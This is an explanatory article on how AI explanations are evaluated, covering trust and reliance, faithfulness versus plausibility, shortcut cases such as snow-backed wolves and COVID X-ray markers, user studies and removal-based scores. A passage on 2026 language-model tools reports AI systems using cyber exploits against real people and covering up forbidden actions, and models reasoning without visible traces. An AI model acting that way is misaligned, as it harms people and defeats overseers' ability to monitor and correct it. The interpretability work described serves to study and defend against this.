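# Evaluating AI explanations with people: user trust and what automatic scores miss

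## What an AI explanation is, who needs one, and what it means to trust it

Explainable AI is research into showing people why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. Many models, especially neural networks, reach an answer through millions or billions of small calculations, and a person would learn almost nothing from reading them. Researchers have therefore built methods that turn these calculations into something a person can understand, such as a coloured map laid over an image, a ranked list of factors or a few sentences of text. Anything a developer shows people to convey why a model gave a particular output counts as an explanation, even if the explanation is wrong.

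Researchers mostly grade explanation methods with scores that a program computes without involving people, and far less often observe how people use the explanations. Whether the scores are a good substitute for such observation depends on what an explanation should do, and for whom.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank's model scores applications from 0 to 100, and the bank lends at 60 or above. Her application scores 52.

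The bank could give her a feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. It might start from the average applicant's score of 70, subtract 14 points for her existing debts, 6 for having been in her job only eight months and 3 for a missed card payment, then add 5 for her salary, giving 52. (For a picture or a text, developers usually show these numbers as a heatmap, with the influential pixels or words in a stronger colour.) The 14 points are measured relative to the average applicant, but she may well read them as what she would gain by clearing her debts. If debt and salary interact in the model, paying off the debt could change her score by more or less than 14 points.

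A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, with €3,000 less debt, the applicant would have scored 61 and got the loan. She can act on that, but several such explanations are usually true at once, such as one about a smaller loan or another year in her job, and the bank chooses which one she hears. Some are useless to her, such as that she would have got the loan if she were ten years older.

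The bank could also show her the case of an earlier borrower with nearly the same salary, debts and work history who stopped paying after seven months. She would then have to work out for herself which similarities mattered to the decision.

Finally, the bank might have a language model read the whole file. The text the model writes before its final answer is called a reasoning trace. In hers, the model might go through the payslips, calculate that repayments would take 43% of her take-home pay, compare that with the bank's limit of 40% and refuse the loan. Most people would find this the easiest of the four explanations to follow. But a language model can write a sensible argument for its answer even when something else in the file determined that answer.

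All four concern a single decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this local interpretability and give a rejected loan as an example. Global interpretability means knowing the patterns in the model as a whole, such as a lower score for every applicant who has recently changed jobs.

### Who needs an explanation

Some AI systems don't need to explain their outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where either mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that the system works. They argue that explanations are needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system and so cannot test for all of it. For example, a clinical model might recommend treatments that lower cholesterol, as instructed, without accounting for whether patients will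 keep to them. An accuracy score would not reveal this omission, because nobody included adherence in the model's objective.

At the bank, the loan officer is the user, and she has a few minutes to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. An explanation of how the model generally behaves helps her only if it helps her judge whether this particular recommendation is good.

The engineer who must decide whether the model is fit to release has more time and needs to find faults that testing may miss. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody can list every situation in which a system may fail at a complex task, so testing always leaves gaps. A model can also do well on the tests through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data for a reason that will not hold in use. Suppose most of the bank's past defaults came from one branch that used an outdated form.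 The model could learn to recognise the form and still score well on past data. An engineer who sees the form number at the top of the feature attributions can hold back the release, so an explanation is useful to her when it reveals a fault in the model.

The applicant, who neither chose the model nor runs it, wants to know whether the bank had her data right, whether she has grounds for a complaint, and what she could do differently next time. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigns on this issue, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who get no insight into AI decisions cannot challenge the unfair, discriminatory or mistaken ones.

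EU law gives her some help. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. But a company may offer little in response, as happened in the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the data, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that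 the explanation was accurate.

According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet that standard. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

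Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). People can request these from whoever used the system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which concern decisions a machine takes alone, Article 86 also covers decisions a person takes based on a system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

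The start date of the right in Article 86 is unclear. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but did not change Article 86, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page places in Chapter IX. Read literally, the right has therefore applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and for Annex III systems those rules start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Whether an applicant can invoke Article 86 before then remains open.

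### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the literature gives trust as the reason for explaining models, but the word has several meanings that a study has to distinguish.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI often cites, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the person's decision to follow the system's output or reject it. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, but a person's reliance doesn't always match their trust. For example, a loan officer who distrusts a model may follow it anyway because she has forty files waiting.

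Trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define a trustworthy model as one that can do the particular thing people count on it to do. They call that thing a contract and insist that anyone who discusses trust should specify it. A loan officer might reasonably trust a model to rank applicants by risk but not to treat men and women alike. They also hold that trust requires a risk, such as a default for the officer, or a refusal or an undeservedly high rate for the applicant. An experiment that asks people whether they trust a model therefore does not measure trust if an error has no consequences for them.

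More trust is not always better. Lee and See describe both misuse, where people rely on automation when they should not, and disuse, where they reject automation that would have helped them. A trust rating is a poor measure of either, as an invented example shows. Three loan officers each review the same 100 recommendations from a model, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Officers A and B both rate their trust in the model at 5 out of 7. Officer C, who was warned about AI errors, rates her trust at 3 and overrules one recommendation in five, more or less at random.

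| Officer | Trust rating | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 7 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| B | 5 of 7 | 78 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 93 |
| C | 3 of 7 | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |

A and B report equal trust, but A follows every wrong output, which is over-reliance, while B catches three quarters of them. C is more sceptical than either and does worst. B has calibrated trust, which is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. A questionnaire with a single overall rating cannot detect this. Calibration matters less as models improve, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. If 99 recommendations in 100 were right, A would make only one error by following them all.

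Explanations could help by showing users where a model fails. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time. Suppose an explanation reveals that it does well on one group of people and badly on another. The model has not improved, but its user can now follow it for the first group and decide the other cases without it. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness means that the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

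They add that trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness caused it. If an officer trusts the model because the screen looks professional, she would trust it just as much if the bank installed a worse model behind the same screen, so her trust is unwarranted even if the current model is good. They propose measuring trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, since the officer may have the right level of trust by luck.

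A good explanation of a bad model should therefore lower trust, and Jacovi, Miller and colleagues include this in their statement of explainable AI's purpose. A study that reports only that explanations raised trust does not show whether the model deserved that trust.

People can develop warranted trust in a model from its track record or from its reasoning, much as a patient may trust a doctor because of years of correct diagnoses or because she cites respectable studies. Explanations build trust in the second way. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue that this kind of trust has two requirements. The person must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match the person's own view of how such a decision should be made. An explanation that misdescribes the model fails the first requirement, however reassuring it is.

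### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing models, separates two qualities that researchers often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Other papers call this correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation.

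An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose the bank's model turned the applicant down mainly because of her postcode, but the bank generates its letters with a second program that learned from thousands of letters by human loan officers. She reads in her letter that her debts are too high for her income. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and if she acts on it, she may spend a year paying off debt only to be refused again for the same reason. For the model that learned to recognise an outdated form, a feature attribution with the form number at the top is faithful but implausible, because most readers would assume that the explanation tool had broken.

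Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where legal consequences follow. For example, a judge might see a prediction that someone will reoffend and mistake the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training pushes language models towards explanations that sound right, and that most evaluations of models' explanations of their own behaviour also measure plausibility. In its example, a doctor accepts an unfaithful explanation from a diagnostic system without checking it and harms the patient.

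Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers cannot find out which explanations are faithful by asking people, since anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that better performance by users does not prove faithfulness. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by following the sensible-looking heatmaps and rejecting the silly ones, although no heatmap reflected anything the model did.

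The example is extreme, and such an explanation may be enough for a loan officer if it helps her decide better, at least until neat heatmaps no longer tend to accompany right answers. It would not help the engineer, who would look for the fault in the wrong place, or the applicant, who is entitled under a Court of Justice ruling to the principles the company actually applied. No explanation short enough to read can be perfectly faithful, because it has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness for each model and task.

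### Three levels of evaluation

How, then, should a researcher test an explanation method? Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. For example, loan officers would decide applications with and without explanations, and the bank would see who repaid. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also comparing the AI's explanations with ones written by human experts. These studies are hard to run because they require specialists' time, careful experimental design and, for loans, years of waiting. They provide strong evidence about whether explanations improve the decisions they were meant to improve, but only for the task and users tested. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, finds that researchers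 in its field rarely run such studies.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants are cheaper and much easier to find than loan officers, so researchers can run larger experiments and control more of the conditions. In the simplest design, participants see two explanations and pick the better one, which measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. In forward simulation, participants see an application and an explanation and predict the model's output. They must predict it even when the model is wrong, so a participant who only judges the application well will miss the model's mistakes. In counterfactual simulation, participants name a change to the application that would turn a refusal into an approval. Both simulation tasks test whether participants understand the model, but neither can establish that an experienced, busy loan officer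 would use the explanation as the participants did.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a program instead of people to score explanations. The program might count the factors an explanation uses, or delete the words a heatmap marks as important and measure how much the model's output changes. This takes little besides computing time, so researchers can compare many methods on many models. It also suits methods too immature to test on people and cases where doing so would be unethical. But a good score shows only that an explanation has the property the program measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation.

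In 2017 they listed the question of which computed scores suit which real applications as an open problem. They proposed a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and cells showing how well people did the task with that method. They conceded that filling it in would be expensive, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application.

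## Case reports: model flaws that accuracy scores missed

The usual argument for giving engineers explanations rests on a few well-known cases. In each, a model did well on held-out data (examples its developers had kept out of training), but someone then examined how it reached its answers and found a shortcut.

### Asthma, snow and X-ray markers

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived,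 so guessing gives 0.5.) But the project had also trained a model made of rules that a person could read, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Sending asthmatics home because a model had learned this pattern would have deprived them of the treatment that lowered their death rate. Testing the model on held-out records could not expose the flaw, because the asthmatics in those records had also gone to intensive care. A corrected model would probably have scored slightly worse on those records.

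The researchers knew several ways to correct how the neural networks handled asthma, but they rejected the networks and chose logistic regression because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. The networks might also have learned, for the same reason, that pregnancy lowers risk. Nobody had seen the asthma rule inside a neural network. The researchers inferred it from the readable models, which had learned it from the same kind of data. The case therefore supports using models that people can read, but it provides little evidence about explanations added to models that people can't read.

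Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on the records of 14,199 of the patients. It adds up a separate contribution from each factor, plus a few from pairs of factors, and a doctor can inspect every contribution as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains those effects too. An expert can delete or redraw the graphs for these factors. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression and the 0.846 of random forests, whose models people cannot read, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here.

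Researchers planted the most famous shortcut on purpose. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single input with a much simpler one and reports which words or image regions most affect the prediction. To test whether LIME could expose a bad model, they trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier predicted "wolf" for any picture with snow, or with a light background at the bottom.

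Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

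In this experiment, explaining a bad model lowered trust, as it should. But no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. The ten pictures also included both mistakes that hinted at the model's flaw, and almost half the students had thought of snow before they saw the explanations. The students did not judge a sound classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether LIME would have lowered their trust in one too.

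The same paper has a less famous example in which the classifier with the higher test score was the worse one. It sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but it relied partly on message headers and authors' names. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects it was right 57.3% of the time, barely better than chance. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of these clues, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, mostly picked the better classifier after seeing explanations of both side by side. But they had an advantage over most engineers, because they knew that one of the two was worse and could compare them.

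During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups announced models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way to find out what they learned. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. This created an unintended flaw, because a model could predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the two collections.

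The models did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Heatmaps suggested why. Although they sometimes highlighted the lungs, they often highlighted the image edges, arrows and other annotations, or the small markers radiologists use to tell left from right, which looked different in the two collections.

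DeGrave and colleagues tested the heatmaps by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and running the model again. The model's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Only four of these swaps raised the odds for the negative image more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the odds for the positive image more.

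The poor result on the Spanish X-rays had already suggested a problem before anyone made a heatmap, and earlier research had found that pneumonia models can exploit text on X-rays, so DeGrave and colleagues had some idea of what to look for. The explanations still added something that testing in new hospitals could not, because patients' positions also differed between the positive and negative images in the Spanish data, and a model that used position would keep part of its score there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease, and that an outside test alone may not catch a bad model.

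How much harm such models did is unclear. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that multiple hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, perhaps only for research. DeGrave told the outlet that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Why the test score stays high

A model can score well on a test set and still be poor at diagnosis. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, and 950 of them carry a marker that always matches the diagnosis. Model A follows the marker wherever there is one, so it gets all 950 right. For the other 50 images it has to use the lungs, and because it learned little about lungs, it gets only 30 right, or 60%. Its overall accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. If the marker is removed from every image, Model A has to use the lungs throughout, and its accuracy falls to 60%.

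Model B never learned to use the marker and reads the lungs correctly 90% of the time, with or without markers. Model A scores eight percentage points higher than B on the original test set, but would score thirty points lower in a hospital without markers.

In general, if a fraction *s* of the test images contains a perfectly reliable shortcut and the model is right on a fraction *q* of the other images, its test accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*. With *s* at 0.95, a model that only guesses on images without the shortcut (*q* = 0.5) scores 97.5%. A model that reads lungs well (*q* = 0.9), which is the ability that matters in use, scores 99.5%, only two points higher.

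An engineer who suspected the marker could find the fault without an explanation by measuring accuracy separately on images with the marker (100%) and without it (60%). But she would have to think of the marker first, among the thousands of things in a test set that she could check. An explanation is attractive because it might point to the marker before she has thought of it.

### Looking for a flaw nobody has named

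The cases above cannot show how often explanations expose hidden shortcuts, because engineers write up the shortcuts they find. When someone checks a hundred heatmaps, sees nothing odd and releases a faulty model, there is nothing to publish, and often nobody learns that the heatmaps missed something. If explanations exposed one hidden shortcut in ten, the published cases would look much the same as if they exposed nine in ten. To estimate the rate, researchers have to plant flaws and count how many people catch them.

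Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a neural network on the pictures. The network was still right 97% of the time when shown only the backgrounds, so it had certainly learned them. The heatmaps from all 15 explanation methods reflected this. They were compared with a map of what the network responded to in the background alone, and scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on a computed measure of visual similarity, where identical pictures score 1.

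In the human part of the study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating was 4, 4 or 3 for a sound model, depending on which of three heatmap methods participants saw, and 2, 2 or 3 for a model that used the background. Most of them noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway.

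They were much firmer about a model trained on wrongly labelled pictures, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. But they mostly said this was because its predictions were wrong, which anyone who knows dog breeds can see without a heatmap. Looking for wrong predictions doesn't help detect a shortcut, since a model that uses one is usually right on the images at hand. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

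These testers at least saw pictures that contained the suspicious background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when an engineer doesn't know what the shortcut is. They trained one model to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every training image from one age group. If the engineer's sample includes no tagged images, the heatmaps have no tag to highlight. They may differ from the heatmaps of a model trained without the tags, but she has no such model for comparison.

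On tagged images, heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model was using it, and to a considerable degree also when it was not. Guided backpropagation picked out the tag best but was also the most prone to these false alarms, so an engineer who trusted it might discard a good model.

The researchers also tried a shortcut without a clear outline, a slight blur of the background, and no heatmap method revealed it reliably. Shortcuts without a clear outline also occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes separate programs, each trained to look for one kind of shortcut in collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A heatmap has no particular spot to highlight for sharpness and contrast because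 they are properties of the whole image, but the programs could find them because somebody had thought to test for them.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a larger user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants again judged dog-breed classifiers on the five-point scale, but this time the researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the output of TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a predefined concept such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

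| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the shortcut model, and that after a warning only TCAV did. Heatmaps and concepts still gave unwarned participants some information. People who saw them rated the shortcut model one point lower than the sound one, whereas people who saw only predictions rated both the same. But the lower rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, which suggests indecision about the faulty model rather than rejection. The influential training images did not help people tell the models apart.

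TCAV succeeded after a warning because it can test only for concepts that someone has already defined, so a shortcut such as the hospital tag has to be named in advance. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using all these methods to confirm a suspicion, by taking images that contain the suspected shortcut and checking whether the explanation for the relevant answer points to it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Its evidence is a computed score designed to compare all types of explanation methods when nobody knows the shortcut. The two results are compatible, because a program may be able to detect differences between explanations of sound and faulty models that a person looking at a few pictures would miss. To help an engineer, those differences would have to be made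 visible to her.

### Data scientists and their own tools

Participants in such studies may lack practice, so in *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 working data scientists use two popular tools. One was a readable model of the kind that Caruana, a co-author of the paper, had promoted. The other was SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Both models used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and were right about 90% of the time.

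The researchers had introduced errors into the data of a kind that data scientists regularly encounter. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, as someone might carelessly do with missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged exactly 38, and the tools showed this as a spike.

| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
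|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One job category under several names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| 1994 data possibly out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Ways to improve the model, judging from 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The 11 participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections of the four problems planted in the data, although the researchers had directed everyone to the right place by asking, for instance, how age related to income. Participants did much better on the question about old data, but a competent data scientist could answer it without opening the tool. Because all the participants had a tool, the study can't show whether they would have found fewer problems without one.

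A survey of 197 data scientists pointed to the reasons. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts displayed, even after a standard tutorial. Many leaned towards releasing a model despite noticing something suspicious. This happened even when Kaur and colleagues showed them charts manipulated to make no sense, though less often among the more experienced. Some were reassured simply because a tool was publicly available and produced charts. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues would call such trust unwarranted, because both nonsensical and accurate charts produce it.

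### Tools for language models in 2026

Engineers who work on language models often have to explain something the model did rather than a wrong label. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, now spends much of its time investigating such incidents to learn what the model was representing internally when it acted and what in the situation drove its decision. Unlike the husky classifier's flaw, these faults were not planted, so nobody has a known correct answer to check the findings against.

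For years the team's main aim was to break a neural network into understandable components and work out how they produce its behaviour. That has proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey described a shift towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Turning a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, from complete reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

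Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This adds to the urgency because it leaves engineers with less reasoning to read.

One of the new tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. The original version averages over many positions in a text, including some noisy enough to spoil the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the positions into groups, mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious words at the end. In their own evaluations, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors, though they ask other researchers to treat the result as preliminary.

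## Computed scores: how explanations are graded without people

A program typically grades an explanation without people by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the result with what the explanation implies. Quantus, a software toolkit for this work, offers more than 30 scores, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026).

### The case for leaving people out

Scoring explanations with programs costs little, and anyone can rerun the programs and get the same result. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 20,000 explanations with 11 variants of the same procedures. By contrast, the larger of the user studies on planted shortcuts needed 200 participants to compare three kinds of explanation.

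Researchers would need computed scores even if user studies cost nothing, because people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg do not want any human judgement in tests of faithfulness. A thought experiment in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) supports their position. If a developer keeps an explanation but replaces the system behind it with one that decides differently, users will find the explanation exactly as convincing as before, although it no longer describes the system.

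A developer who relied on users' approval to judge explanations would have no protection against ones that are convincing but false. Rejected loan applicants might well prefer a letter that falsely cites their debts to one that correctly cites their postcode. If the bank revised its letters to raise applicants' ratings, it would get steadily better at misleading them.

Asking people to mark the right explanation in advance does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person's marks reflect how the model should have decided, but researchers need to explain its wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg would also test models that supposedly explain themselves. For example, many researchers treated attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh words against each other, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

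Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose that user studies test how well an explanation is presented to its audience, and that programs do most of the testing of the machinery that generates it.

### Removal tests

If an explanation correctly identifies the parts of the input that matter, removing them should change the output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used this idea to build two scores for images. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in order of their claimed importance and records the model's probability for its original answer after each step. The faster the probability falls, the better the heatmap. For the insertion score, the program starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds the most important pixels first. A good heatmap should make the probability rise quickly.

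Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4* (2023), a benchmark of explanation methods, write the deletion score as an average fall. If *f*(*x*ₖ) is the model's probability after the removal of the *k* top-ranked parts, and there are *L* steps, then

average fall = (1 / (*L* + 1)) × Σ [*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*ₖ)], summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, *L*.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets, use two related scores for highlighted words:

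comprehensiveness = *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(whole text) − *p*(highlighted words alone)

Here *p* is the model's probability for its original answer. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's answer depended on the highlighted words. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the highlighted words alone should support the answer nearly as well as the whole text does. For methods that rank words instead of selecting a subset, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

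Suppose a model reads the film review "Not a dull moment anywhere" and gives a probability of 0.90 that it is positive. Method A ranks the words in the order "not", "dull", "moment", "anywhere", "a". Method B gives the same ranking but puts "dull" before "not". The program can remove a word by cutting it out or by replacing it with a blank. The probabilities here are invented.

| Words removed | Probability if cut out | Probability if blanked |
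|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Not" (A's first step) | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| "Dull" (B's first step) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| "Not" and "dull" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Three, four or five words | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With cutting, the falls for method A are 0, 0.80, 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, an average of 0.39. Method B averages 0.34, so A scores better. With blanks, B scores better, averaging 0.38 to A's 0.28.

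Deleting "not" leaves "a dull moment anywhere", which is an insult. But if a blank replaces "not", the phrase resembles "never a dull moment", and the probability stays high. Blanking "dull" instead lowers it, because "not a ___ moment anywhere" resembles "not a funny moment anywhere". Neither way of removing a word is wrong, and the model and both explanations stayed the same throughout.

Suppose also that the model gives "not dull" on its own a probability of 0.80. If both words are highlighted and removal means cutting them, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Jacovi and Goldberg trace removal tests to the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they do not endorse. It fails in this example because "not" reverses the meaning of "dull".

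Images raise the same problem, and Petsiuk and colleagues already filled in missing pixels differently for their two scores. For insertion they started from a blurred picture, because the classifier might label an oval patch on a flat grey canvas a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 heatmap methods by deletion score on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking changed substantially depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that this happens in a model that multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding the same amount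 of noise to each changes the output three times as much through the first pixel, so the first matters more. Methods that measure a pixel's contribution therefore score best when pixels are set to zero, and methods that measure the model's sensitivity to a pixel score best when noise is added.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but this was because the score depended mainly on how the model handles strange images. About 80% of the score came from pictures so incomplete that they were unlike anything in the model's training data.

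### Overlap tests

Overlap tests compare a heatmap with a region that a person has marked. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its strongest point falls inside a box that a person drew around the object, and the method's score is hits / (hits + misses). Intersection over union uses the whole highlighted region. It divides the area that the highlighted and marked regions share by the total area they cover together. If a person marks four words and a method highlights three, including two of the marked words, the score is 2/5 = 0.4. DeYoung and colleagues count a highlighted passage as a match only if it scores above 0.5.

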